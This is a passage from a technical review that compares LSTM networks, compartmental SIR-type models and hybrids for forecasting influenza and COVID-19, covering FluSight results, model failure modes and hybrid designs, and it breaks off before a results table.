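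The type labels are fairly crude. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* explains that the agency assigned them by searching each team's description for keywords, then consulted the teams. "SEIR" and "compartment" made a model mechanistic, while "lstm", "random forest" and "Bayesian" all counted as AI/ML. A Bayesian SEIR model could therefore have both labels without containing a neural network. In the 2022–23 results, Influpaint, a diffusion model based on an image-generation method, has only the statistical label. Comparing mechanistic models with AI/ML models is thus a poor substitute for comparing SIR-type models with LSTMs.

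### The most recent influenza seasons

In 2023–24, the FluSight ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models the CDC evaluated, losing only to UMass-flusion. The persistence baseline beat nine of the contributed models. The following season, PSI-PROF was the best influenza model by WIS, according to Delphi, the forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. Its developers had also submitted PSI-DICE, the mechanistic model that came third in each of the first two seasons with the new target.

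For 2025–26, CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) scored 39 of the 53 submitted models, excluding those that covered less than 75% of the forecast targets. The ensemble ranked seventh. Twelve models, including the ensemble, beat the persistence baseline in every jurisdiction, though some of the other 27 may still have beaten it on average. Google's science AI model ranked first, according to Shamsi's *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (2026).

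Admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The ensemble's 50% and 95% ranges missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. Two years earlier, its 50% range had also missed the rise in November and the fall in January. Sudden changes evidently remain a problem despite better models, at least for an ensemble that takes the median of the submissions. If half the models forecast a peak this week and half forecast further growth, the median will tend to fall between the two.

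Forecasters in Germany had similar trouble with the 2024–25 season. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time system with eight models for two main targets: visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. Early figures were incomplete, so the system first estimated how much late reports would raise them (nowcasting), then forecast from the corrected series.

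Most of the German models beat simple benchmarks, and their prediction ranges were generally reliable. But many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe infections, they predicted a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. Some nowcasts were too high in early January because of the Christmas break, which may have made forecasting harder. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently beat the individual models, unlike ensembles in earlier projects of this kind. A median of eight models gives less protection against individual models' errors than a median of several dozen, especially if most of the models make the same mistake about the peak.

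### How few entries were LSTMs

Plain LSTMs have rarely appeared in these hubs. None of the 28 models in the COVID-19 death comparison has LSTM in its name, nor does any model in the FluSight results for 2021–22 and 2022–23. A chart of national influenza forecasts from CDC (2026), dated 21 February, lists 36 models, including one with SIR in its name and another called DeepOutbreak, but none with LSTM in its name. Some teams may still have used an LSTM under another name or as part of an ensemble.

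Among models with published real-time results for cases, Facebook's recurrent network is probably the most similar to an LSTM. It did worse than a persistence forecast at three of the four horizons in the county-level comparison by Lucas and colleagues.

The hubs therefore provide good evidence about compartmental models, since teams submitted many of them and they ranked anywhere from first to last. The hubs provide little evidence about LSTMs, because the AI/ML group's results could come from random forests or some other method, and nobody knows how many teams tried an LSTM and decided not to submit it.

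### The US military's LSTM

The US military health system has tested a plain LSTM on influenza, though not in a public hub. Each week, its surveillance branch forecasts the percentage of outpatient visits that are for influenza across all US military hospitals and clinics. *Forecasting Influenza with the Long Short-Term Memory Model* (Cherukuri, Bova and colleagues, 2025) compared an LSTM with the branch's ten existing models and their average for the 2023–24 season. Those ten included a naive forecast, ARIMA, a random forest and another neural network.

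The LSTM had the lowest median WIS after a log transformation, at 0.3 one week ahead and 0.4 two weeks ahead. A vector autoregressive model, a statistical method that predicts several series together from their recent values, had the lowest median percentage error, at 37.5%. The two measures can rank models differently because narrower forecast ranges can also improve the WIS, and the LSTM's ranges were considerably narrower than the ensemble's.

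Medians also barely reflect the forecasts' large errors at the peak, because it lasted only two of the 33 weeks. Influenza accounted for 0.5% of visits in the second-to-last week of 2023 and 0.8% in the last, but the LSTM and the ensemble predicted only 0.17 to 0.2%. Those are the weeks when a clinic most needs a forecast. Cherukuri and colleagues suggest that the network did poorly because it was trained on the 2022–23 season alone. That season supplied 33 weekly values, while even a single layer of 50 units, the size they used, has more than 10,000 parameters.

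Cherukuri and colleagues also left out scores of exactly zero, which have no logarithm. A WIS of zero means that the median and both ends of every range equaled the outcome, so leaving out these scores removed some apparently perfect forecasts and may have biased the comparison.

The LSTM's forecasts probably weren't made in real time either. The branch issued the other models' forecasts week by week during the season, but it appears to have run the LSTM afterwards to decide whether to add it to the ensemble. None of the other models listed was compartmental, so beating them in real time still wouldn't have shown whether an LSTM or an SIR-type model forecasts influenza better.

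## When does each kind of model fail, and why?

LSTMs and compartmental models both tend to forecast poorly at turning points. An LSTM also tends to fail when the future differs from its training data. A compartmental model tends to fail when its assumptions about transmission stop holding, or when several sets of parameters fit the early counts equally well but lead to different forecasts.

### Too little data at the start

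Early in an outbreak, an LSTM has few examples to learn from, and none of them shows how a wave ends. In *Time Series Forecasting of COVID-19 transmission in Canada Using LSTM Networks*, Chimmula and Zhang (2020) used Canadian data up to 31 March 2020. Canada reported its first case in the last week of January, so the series covered fewer than 70 days. They trained their LSTM on 80% of it, or about 54 days. With a 14-day input window and a one-day horizon, that would give about 40 examples, while even the eight-unit network described earlier has 329 parameters.

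Their model predicted that cases would peak within two weeks and that the epidemic would end around June 2020, with small clusters possible until December. They report an accuracy of 93.4% for short-term forecasts and 92.67% for long-term ones. But the test data covered only about 13 days in March, so these figures don't show how accurate a forecast for June would be.

The predicted peak was about right. *COVID-19 epidemiology in Canada from January to December 2020* reports that the first wave peaked in mid-April. Cases then fell, and a review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Regression Methods in the Problem of COVID-19 Spread*, judged the June date accurate for the first wave. That is generous, because Chimmula and Zhang expected the whole pandemic to end within three months. Canada had 122,392 confirmed cases by 17 August, according to *Model-based forecasting for Canadian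 COVID-19 data*, and 725,495 by 21 January 2021, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Statement from the Chief Public Health Officer of Canada on January 21* (2021). About 83% of the January total therefore came after 17 August. In early April 2021 Canada still averaged 6,873 new cases a day, according to the agency's *Statement from the Chief Public Health Officer of Canada on April 12* (2021).

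*COVID-19 epidemiology in Canada* attributes the first decline to public health measures. People later followed the recommendations less closely, and by early August the reproduction number was above 1 again. Data ending on 31 March could not show how long people would keep their distance. Chimmula and Zhang say their network has the advantage of needing no assumptions about epidemiological parameters, but a forecast that the epidemic will end for good still assumes that nothing will restart it.

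A second network, trained on Italian data, had a larger error in its short-term forecasts for Canada (a root mean squared error of 51 instead of 35). Another country's data can supply more examples, but Italy's epidemic, like Canada's, had not ended by 31 March.

A compartmental model would not necessarily have predicted the end correctly. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, or its end even after the turning point. Forecasts are reliable for a short time before the possible curves diverge extremely fast.

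### Waves outside the training range

More training data improve a forecast only if they resemble the period being forecast. The arrival of Alpha in Japan caused a distribution shift, meaning that new data followed patterns absent from the training data, and the LSTM in *Infectivity Upsurge by COVID-19 Viral Variants in Japan* underestimated the variant's effect for weeks. A holiday can cause a similar problem. Rashed and Hirata suggest their earlier model did poorly around New Year 2021 because its training data included no comparable season. Most hospitals also closed from 28 December to 3 January, which reduced testing and probably moved some cases into the following week's counts.

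A wave can also be too large for the network to predict. Every hidden value $h_i$ lies between −1 and 1, so a linear output layer with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, called the bias, has a ceiling:

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i w_i h_i < b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

The forecast is highest when every hidden value is close to 1 or −1 and has the same sign as its weight. Training fixes the weights and the bias, so no input can raise a trained model's forecast above this maximum.

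Suppose a network has three units with weights of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.1. Its output cannot exceed 1.5. In the invented town, where 0 stands for 5 cases a day and 1 for 400, that limit is 1.5 × 395 + 5, or about 598 cases a day. The network therefore cannot forecast the later peak of 900, however steeply cases are rising.

Toller, Geiger and Hussain (2024) prove in *Activation Bottleneck* that a standard LSTM cannot follow a series that grows without limit. They also trained one on a straight line from −10 to 10 and tested it from −20 to 20. It struggled, while an LSTM with linear functions in place of $\tanh$ followed the line easily. Case counts cannot grow forever, but a similar problem arises whenever a wave goes far beyond the training range. Toller and colleagues recommend frequently retraining any standard LSTM used on such data.

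Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, measured how often the ceiling matters for LSTMs that predict river flow from weather. They trained a separate model for each of 531 US river basins. In a ten-year test, more than 6,000 observed flows were above the ceiling of their basin's model. When the researchers trained one model on all the basins, only ten flows were above its ceiling, because the higher flows in the training data had led to larger output weights. Training one model on many regions should help case forecasts in the same way, provided that some region has already had a large wave.

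The ceiling can be lower than the highest value in the training data. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on data from 196 Swiss catchments, which included one flood of 183 mm a day. The average ceiling was 73 mm, and the forecasts never exceeded 60 mm, even when the input was 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. One reason is that the gates kept much of the extreme rainfall out of the cell state. Flows above 73 mm were also so rare, at about 0.01% of the training data, that fitting them would hardly have lowered the average error. An epidemic peak lasts for weeks and makes up more of the training data, so a ceiling below the training maximum is probably less likely with case counts.

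Taking logarithms of the counts raises the ceiling. In the invented town, an output of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale corresponds to about 3,600 cases a day instead of 598. Predicting the change in the logarithm goes further, because it removes the fixed limit on the count:

$$r_{T+1} = \ln\frac{y_{T+1}}{y_T}, \qquad \hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T\, e^{\hat{r}_{T+1}}$$

If an LSTM predicts the weekly change in the natural logarithm of cases, large waves look more like small ones, and a ceiling on the network's output limits weekly growth rather than the number of cases. With a ceiling of 0.5, the forecast can still rise by 65% a week, from 400 cases to 660 and then to about 1,090.

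Some kinds of distribution shift remain. For example, a variant that spreads faster than any earlier one can exceed the limit on growth. Small counts also make the target very noisy. A rise from two cases to four gives the same value as a rise from 2,000 to 4,000, but the smaller rise may be due to chance.

### Repeating the latest count

Training on squared error favours forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If cases are equally likely to rise or fall by 10% next week, that average is this week's count. A network that can't reliably predict the direction may therefore learn to repeat the latest value. Such forecasts score well on a smoothed series because it changes little from one day to the next.

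*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that on a chart, a forecast that repeats the latest value seems to follow the true curve closely because the eye picks up the small horizontal gap between the lines. The forecast error is the vertical gap, which can be much larger. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes an LSTM whose stock-price forecasts looked almost perfect but lagged behind the actual price.

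The table shows invented weekly counts and the one-week-ahead forecasts of a network with this fault.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 144 | 120 |
| Forecast from the week before | – | 104 | 123 | 148 | 178 | 149 |

The network's overall MAE is 25.0 cases, compared with 25.2 for persistence, but these averages hide a difference between rising and falling weeks. While cases rise, the network is slightly better because it adds a few cases to the latest count. When cases fall, it is worse, with an average error of 31.5 cases, compared with 26.5 for persistence.

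Another test comes from wind-power forecasting. Maximilian Du (2019), in *Improving LSTM Neural Networks for Better Short-Term Wind Power Predictions*, shifts the forecasts back by one step and compares the errors before and after the shift:

$$\text{Naive Ratio} = \frac{\text{mean of } |\hat{y}_t - y_t|}{\text{mean of } |\hat{y}_{t+1} - y_t|}$$

The ratio is 0 for a perfect forecast and infinite for forecasts that only repeat the previous value. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts are closer to the previous value than to the one they were meant to predict. In the example, the shift reduces the error from 25.0 to 4.2 cases, so the ratio is about 6. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the shift should be two weeks.

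A model can beat persistence and still fail this test. One of Du's LSTMs had an average error of 1.13% of the wind farm's capacity, compared with 1.45% for persistence, but failed with a Naive Ratio of 1.35. A modified network lowered the error to 0.44% and the ratio to 0.68.

*Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* suggests predicting the relative change in price instead of the price itself. With case counts, this makes it obvious when a model is just repeating the latest count, because its forecasts form a flat line near zero. But it doesn't add any information about when cases will start to rise or fall. *Error and optimism bias regularization* found that neither moving averages nor LSTMs could predict a surge quickly in COVID-19 data from Washington State.

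Peaks are also difficult because an LSTM does not represent the falling number of susceptible people. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, note that most data-driven models lack a mechanism for this decline. When they added such a mechanism to three statistical models, the average error for US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave fell by about 21%. None of the three was an LSTM, but the improvement suggests that leaving out the mechanism makes forecasts less accurate.

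### The same early growth, different peaks

A compartmental model includes the supply of susceptible people, but early counts do not show how soon it will end the wave. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the SIR equation for infected people becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx (\beta - \gamma) I, \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

The growth rate gives the difference between $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but neither value separately. Daily new infections are $\beta I$, but the forecaster does not know how many people were infected at the start, so a higher $\beta$ with fewer initial infections produces the same early counts. *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections* (2020) derives a similar result for the total of infected and recovered people.

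The table compares two epidemics that both begin by growing about 20% a day.

| | $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | 3 | 2 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Share infected at the peak | 30% | 15% |
| Highest share newly infected in a day | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 80% |

The peak shares come from the formula $1 - (1 + \ln R_0)/R_0$, which assumes that almost everyone is susceptible at the start. The number of people infected at once differs by a factor of two, but the highest daily incidence differs by only about 15%, because people in the second epidemic recover twice as fast. The uncertainty therefore matters less for forecasting daily cases than for estimating how many people are infected at once.

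When case counts are noisy, an SIR model's $R_0$ stays hard to estimate for longer. In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million with $\beta = 0.21$ and $\gamma = 0.07$, values that roughly match New York City before its lockdown. They added random errors to the daily counts 1,000 times and fitted the model each time. The estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ rose and fell together, so their difference hardly changed. But their ratio, $R_0$, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, although the true value was 3 and the data ran until more than half the population had been infected. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day throughout, so cleaner data would give a narrower range.

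*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) likewise finds that estimates of the initial growth rate quickly approach the true value, while $\beta$ and $\gamma$ remain uncertain. A short-term forecast can therefore be good even when the forecast of the peak is poor. Modellers often take some parameters from earlier studies, for example by fixing $\gamma$ at 0.1. This gives a single estimate of $\beta$, but if the true $\gamma$ is 0.2, the predicted number of people infected at the peak will be twice the true number.

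### Assumptions that stop holding

Even a well-estimated $\beta$ describes only past behaviour. People may cut their contacts when hospitals fill up and resume them when cases fall, and a model that holds $\beta$ at its latest value will miss both changes.

Unreported cases can also make a compartmental model overestimate how many people are still susceptible. If a city of a million has reported 30,000 cases and the model treats these as all its infections, it calculates that 97% of people are susceptible. If only one infection in ten was reported, the true figure is 70%. With $R_0 = 3$, the model's estimate of $R_t$ is 2.9, when the correct value is 2.1.

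The basic SIR model also assumes that every infected person is equally likely to meet anyone else. But people with many contacts tend to catch the infection early, and once they are immune, transmission can slow sooner than the model predicts.

Finally, a plain SIR model assumes permanent immunity, so it can miss the next wave. If immunity lasts a year on average and 600,000 people have recovered, about 1,600 of them become susceptible again each day. A modeller can add a flow from recovered back to susceptible, but has to estimate its rate before many reinfections have occurred.

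*Real-time forecasting of COVID-19-related hospital strain in France* evaluates COVIDici, a mechanistic model that forecast how many intensive-care beds COVID-19 patients would occupy. Its forecasts were far off at the peaks and troughs of waves. Four weeks ahead, it greatly overpredicted the peaks and was late to detect new waves. A combination of two statistical models made similar errors. COVIDici relied on intensive-care admissions, which can take about two weeks to reflect a change in infections. Changes in behaviour and in the effect of government measures may have added to the errors. Hub forecasts of cases and deaths were similarly too low as waves rose and too high as they fell.

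Rashed and Hirata found that Google's SEIR-based forecasts for Japan could also switch between a rising and a falling trend within a day or two. One possible reason is that when $R_t$ is close to 1, a small change in $\beta$ can reverse the trend. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a $\beta$ of 0.105 makes infections rise by 15% over 28 days, while a $\beta$ of 0.095 makes them fall by 13%.

### Questions about policy

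Frequent policy changes make forecasting harder for both kinds of model. In autumn 2020, when Germany and Poland were changing their restrictions rapidly, most models struggled to beat a persistence baseline for cases, according to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. In early 2021, most models beat it for most targets.

A government may also want to know what a policy would do before adopting it. A compartmental model can represent an untried lockdown because contact is part of $\beta$. If a lockdown reduces transmission by a share $c$, the modeller replaces $\beta$ with $(1-c)\beta$ and runs the equations again. A vaccine programme moves people out of the susceptible compartment. If $v$ susceptible people receive the vaccine each day and it protects a share $e$ of them from infection, the equation becomes

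$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N} - e v$$

A compartmental model's forecast for a lockdown depends on how much the lockdown is assumed to reduce transmission. In the million-person city with 1,000 infected people, $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, if a lockdown halves transmission, infections grow by 5% a day and reach about 3,900 after four weeks. If it cuts transmission by 70%, they shrink by 1% a day to about 750. The equations are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which effect is right.

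Compartmental forecasts are just as sensitive to assumptions about vaccination. With $R_0 = 3$ and no immunity from infection, two-thirds of the population must be protected to bring $R_t$ down to 1. A vaccine that protects 90% of recipients can do this if 74% of people take it, but one that protects 60% can't, even if everyone takes it.

An LSTM trained only on observed data cannot reliably forecast the effect of a policy that is absent from that data. If its inputs include a lockdown indicator that was 0 on every training day, the weights on that indicator keep their random starting values, because training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Setting the indicator to 1 then changes the forecast by an arbitrary amount.

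Past lockdowns in the training data do not solve the problem, because governments usually impose them when cases are surging. Mobility data do not solve it either. Rashed and Hirata point out that more movement can cause more infections, but rising infections also alarm people and keep them at home. In Japan, which had no strict lockdown, this response was voluntary.

Suppose that in every past surge, mobility fell by 30% and cases doubled over the following week because many people were already infected. In quiet weeks, mobility was normal and cases were flat. An LSTM can learn that a 30% fall in mobility precedes a doubling of cases, which is useful for forecasting because the fall is a sign of a surge. But if a government enters a 30% fall to see what a lockdown would do, the network may predict that the lockdown will double cases.

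Du and colleagues list the ability to analyse policies such as mask mandates as a strength of mechanistic models. In these models, less contact always means less transmission, so they cannot produce the absurd answer in the lockdown example. But if modellers estimate the size of the effect from the same history, reverse causation can bias that estimate too. The effect can also change over time, as the link between mobility and transmission did during 2020. A sound policy projection should therefore show results for a range of effect sizes.

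### How each kind fares

Small counts are difficult for both kinds of model, because chance can outweigh the trend. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* finds that milder outbreaks are generally harder to learn, even though they provide more days of data before the peak. The SIR equations also treat people as a continuous quantity and leave out chance. With $R_0 = 3$, they always predict an epidemic from one imported case, but in a version of the model with random infections and recoveries, the chain of infection dies out a third of the time.

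| Condition | LSTM | Compartmental model |
|---|---|---|
| Early outbreak | Poor with local data alone, because it has few examples and none of a wave ending | Can estimate growth early, but the peak depends on assumed values |
| Steady wave | Often good at short horizons, though it may only be repeating the latest count | Often good at short horizons if $\beta$ is up to date |
| New variant | Tends to forecast too low until it has trained on several weeks of new data, unless it has timely variant data | Misses the rise unless the variant has its own transmission rate |
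| Policy change | Unreliable for an untried policy, and can confuse cause and effect for a familiar one | Can represent the policy, but only as well as the modeller knows its effect |
| Small counts | Noisy inputs and targets, though pooling regions may help | Parameters are uncertain, and the basic equations leave out chance |

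## Does combining the two work better?

A hybrid model joins a neural network to compartmental equations. The equations add information missing from case counts alone, such as the fact that susceptible people eventually run short, and the network can estimate a changing transmission rate. In retrospective tests, the best hybrids have forecast better than plain networks, but several others have done worse. One that relied on unsuitable equations did worse than a persistence baseline.

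Designs that combine the two differ mainly in how they use the network. It can predict the rates in the compartmental model's equations, learn to produce curves that follow those equations, or train on epidemics simulated with them.

### Predicting the transmission rate

Bousquet, Conrad and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning forecasting using time-varying parameters of the SIRD model for Covid-19*, combine an LSTM with an SIRD model. With the recovery rate $\gamma$ fixed at 1/14, they first find the transmission rate $\beta$ and death rate $\mu$ that best reproduce each past day's compartment sizes from the previous day's. They train the LSTM to predict the next day's $\beta$ and $\mu$ from the current day's values, the sizes of the four compartments, Google's mobility data and the share of tests that are positive. A numerical solver then runs the SIRD equations forward with the predicted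 rates.

With steps of one day and no deaths, that last stage reduces to

$$\hat{c}_{t+1} = \hat{\beta}_{t+1}\,\frac{S_t I_t}{N}, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t - \hat{c}_{t+1}, \qquad I_{t+1} = I_t + \hat{c}_{t+1} - \gamma I_t$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted number of new infections. Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 infected and 900,000 susceptible, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and the network predicts that $\beta$ will fall from 0.20 to 0.16 over three days.

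| Day | Predicted $\beta$ | New infections | Recoveries | Infected at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1,746 | 1,080 | 11,466 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1,645 | 1,147 | 11,964 |

To forecast reported cases, the modeller multiplies the new infections by the share that the authorities detect.

This design avoids the ceiling on a standard LSTM's forecasts, because a limit on $\beta$ restricts how fast cases can grow but not how many there can be. But errors in $\beta$ compound over time. If the true $\beta$ in this city stays at 0.20 and the network predicts 0.22, the forecast is 10% too high on the first day and about 34% too high on the fourteenth.

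Bousquet and colleagues report errors of 0.9 to 4.2% in the number of infected people in France, the United Kingdom, Germany and South Korea. But they drew their test days at random from a single year, which makes errors look smaller than they would be in a real forecast. They also show that a $\beta$ estimated over one week gives better seven-day forecasts than one estimated over the whole year. The whole-year $\beta$ is easy to beat, though, and they did not compare the hybrid with an LSTM that predicts cases directly. They report no scores for their ten-week forecasts, which hold mobility and test positivity at the latest values.

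*Dynamics and Development of the COVID-19 Epidemic in the United States* (Deng, 2020) used a similar method two years earlier. An LSTM and an ordinary deep network each predicted $\beta$ and the recovery rate for the 35 and 42 days after 31 July 2020, and a compartmental model turned these rates into a forecast. Both networks predicted that the reproduction number would drop below 1 between 17 and 19 August, after which the epidemic would start to die out. US cases rose steeply again late that year, so any decline was temporary.

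Deng's forecast also had 3.2 to 3.3 million people infected at once in mid-August. That is about two-thirds of the 5 million cases it predicted the country would have confirmed since January, which is far too many when people are usually infectious for days rather than months. A likely reason is that many recoveries went unrecorded. People then stay in the infected compartment after they have recovered, which distorts the rates used to train the networks.

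The Google-Harvard model is an SEIR-type model that derives its rates from covariates through learned functions called encoders. In *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, Arık, Li and colleagues (2020) explain that they made the encoders interpretable so that epidemiologists could judge whether a forecast was credible. They report that the model's forecasts for US states and counties were more accurate than the alternatives, but in the later county comparison by Lucas and colleagues, it did worse than persistence at every horizon.

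### Penalising curves that break the equations

A physics-informed neural network takes a date as its input and returns the size of every compartment on that date. Its training loss has one term for the distance from the reported data and another for departures from the compartmental equations. For SIR it can take the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2 + \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\left(r_S^2 + r_I^2 + r_R^2\right)$$

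$$r_S = \frac{d\hat{S}}{dt} + \frac{\beta\hat{S}\hat{I}}{N}, \qquad r_I = \frac{d\hat{I}}{dt} - \frac{\beta\hat{S}\hat{I}}{N} + \gamma\hat{I}, \qquad r_R = \frac{d\hat{R}}{dt} - \gamma\hat{I}$$

Here $y_t$ is the reported figure, $\hat{y}_t$ is the network's value for it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Each $r$ is a residual, which is zero when the network's curve follows the equation exactly. For example, with $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.1$, 1,000 infected people and 90% of the population susceptible, the number infected should grow by 270 − 100 = 170 a day. If the network's curve rises by 200 a day instead, $r_I$ is 30, which adds $30^2 = 900$ to the sum.

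Only the $n$ dates in the data term need reported figures, so a modeller can include future dates among the $m$ dates in the penalty. Training can adjust $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the network's weights.

A network whose only input is the date cannot use mobility or other covariates. *EINNs* (Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with two networks. The time module is a physics-informed network that learns the compartments and their changing rates from reported deaths. The feature module is a recurrent network (a GRU) that takes the covariates as input and predicts the same compartments. Training pushes the two modules' internal representations towards each other, so the recurrent network also learns to follow the equations.

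The time module's output can be checked against data only for deaths, and many combinations of susceptible, exposed and infected people could produce the same number of deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore add penalties for curves that move in an impossible direction, such as a susceptible population that grows in a model with permanent immunity.

They tested EINN on COVID-19 in 48 regions over eight months and on influenza in ten regions over five months, forecasting up to eight weeks ahead, and report better short-term and long-term forecasts. They also tried simpler combinations, such as averaging the forecasts of a recurrent network and a compartmental model, or training the network on the compartmental model's curve. These forecasts were often about as accurate as the recurrent network's, but did not follow the epidemic's trend well.

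### Training on simulated epidemics

Compartmental and other epidemic models can also simulate outbreaks for a network to learn from, as they do for Influpaint, the diffusion model that took part in FluSight. Influpaint treats an influenza season as an image, with weeks along one axis, states along the other and hospital admissions as brightness (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026, *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*). The network learns to turn random noise into realistic seasons. To make a forecast, it keeps the weeks observed so far and fills in the rest of the image. It does this 512 times, and the spread of the results gives the forecast's range.

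Lemaitre and Lessler had only 20 seasons of surveillance data but 1,240 simulated seasons. They trained the same model on four mixtures of the two and added up each version's weighted interval score (WIS) over the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons.

| Training data | Total WIS | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 30% surveillance, 70% simulated | 647,816 | – |
| 70% surveillance, 30% simulated | 704,939 | 9% worse |
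| Surveillance only | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 724,125 | 12% worse |

Simulated seasons helped only when mixed with real ones. Training on simulated seasons alone gave the worst results, even though they outnumbered the real seasons by 62 to 1, perhaps because they did not cover enough of the shapes that real epidemics take. The researchers repeated the 20 real seasons many times to make them 30% of the mixture. That share may not be the best in other years, because each row comes from a single trained model and the researchers compared the mixtures on the same seasons they used to score them.

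The real-time results are less consistent. Influpaint ranked 9th of 17 models in 2022–23 and 24th of 27 in 2023–24, when its relative WIS was 1.10, worse than persistence. A later version, run retrospectively on finalized data, would have ranked 5th of 33 in 2023–24. In 2024–25, Influpaint ranked first of 36 in real time by average WIS, but 11th by relative WIS, at 0.71. Its first place is probably due in part to which forecasts each team skipped, since only the relative score adjusts for that. Its 90% ranges were also far too narrow that season, containing only 53% of outcomes.

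### Correcting a finished forecast

Gibson and colleagues, whose correction for the falling number of susceptible people reduced errors during the Omicron wave, leave the original model unchanged. They multiply its forecast for each future period by a factor that shrinks as the predicted total grows:

$$\tilde{y}_{t+h} = \hat{y}_{t+h}\; e^{-\theta\,(\hat{y}_{t+1} + \dots + \hat{y}_{t+h})}$$

With $\theta = 0.0001$, weekly forecasts of 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and 1,728 become 905, 963, 1,001 and 1,010, so steady growth turns into a curve that is about to peak. The researchers choose $\theta$ by checking which value would have improved past forecasts. In a simulated epidemic, $\theta$ stayed at zero until the first wave's growth began to slow, so the method does not help early in a new outbreak.

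Applying the correction afterwards to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble forecasts for June 2021 to May 2023 improved them by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. The correction requires no retraining, so a forecaster could easily try it on an LSTM, though Gibson and colleagues did not.

### Hybrids against plain networks

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*. They tested two compartmental models, 15 types of plain neural network and six hybrids, including their own, STOEP. One dataset has daily COVID-19 cases in Japan's 47 prefectures from April 2020 to September 2021, and the other has daily influenza cases in 11 cities in Zhejiang, China, in 2023 and 2024. They used the first three-quarters of each series for training, the next eighth for validation and the last eighth for testing.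 The table shows the root mean squared error, in cases, for forecasts 14 days ahead.

| Model | Kind | Japan, COVID-19 | Zhejiang, influenza |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | Compartmental | 932 | 147 |
| MetaSIR | Compartmental, with movement between regions | 795 | 199 |
| Graph WaveNet | Plain network | 308 | 94 |
| STAN | Hybrid, equations in the training loss | 399 | 148 |
| MPSTAN | Hybrid, equations inside the network | 332 | 89 |
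| EISTGNN | Hybrid, network predicts the rates | 416 | 95 |
| CausalGNN | Hybrid, network predicts the rates | 332 | 122 |
| MepoGNN | Hybrid, network predicts the rates | 251 | 84 |
| STOEP | Hybrid, network predicts the rates | 230 | 71 |

Four of the six hybrids did worse than Graph WaveNet in Japan, and three did worse in Zhejiang. Three days ahead, STAN, MPSTAN, EISTGNN and CausalGNN all did worse than Graph WaveNet on both datasets. The two best models use a network to predict the rates, but so do EISTGNN and CausalGNN, so the position of the network does not by itself determine how well a hybrid works.

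STOEP uses a network much like Graph WaveNet to predict $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each region, and the MetaSIR equations turn these rates into case counts. Its error was 25% lower than Graph WaveNet's on both datasets. Some of that gain comes from other additions, such as a learned map of which regions influence one another. Ruan and colleagues removed these additions one at a time and reported differences of 1% to 8%, so passing the forecast through the equations probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

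STOEP also sharply reduces $\beta$ in regions that have had few infections. This suppresses noise but could delay the forecast of an outbreak there. Zhejiang's disease control agency now uses the system for daily influenza forecasts, but Ruan and colleagues give no scores for those. They tested STOEP on about two months of Japan's Delta wave and three months of influenza, and did not compare it with a plain LSTM.

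Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an LSTM with several hybrids in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, using simulated epidemics and three years of weekly data on influenza-like illness in the southeastern United States. Their own model, EpiNode, splits the past series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. Neural networks turn these into time-varying rates for an SIRS model, in which recovered people gradually become susceptible again.

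The table gives the root mean squared error for three of the five datasets. A neural ODE learns its equations from the data instead of using epidemiological ones. Su and colleagues ran EINN with two sets of equations, SIRS and SEIRM. SEIRM adds compartments for exposed people and deaths, and assumes that immunity is permanent.

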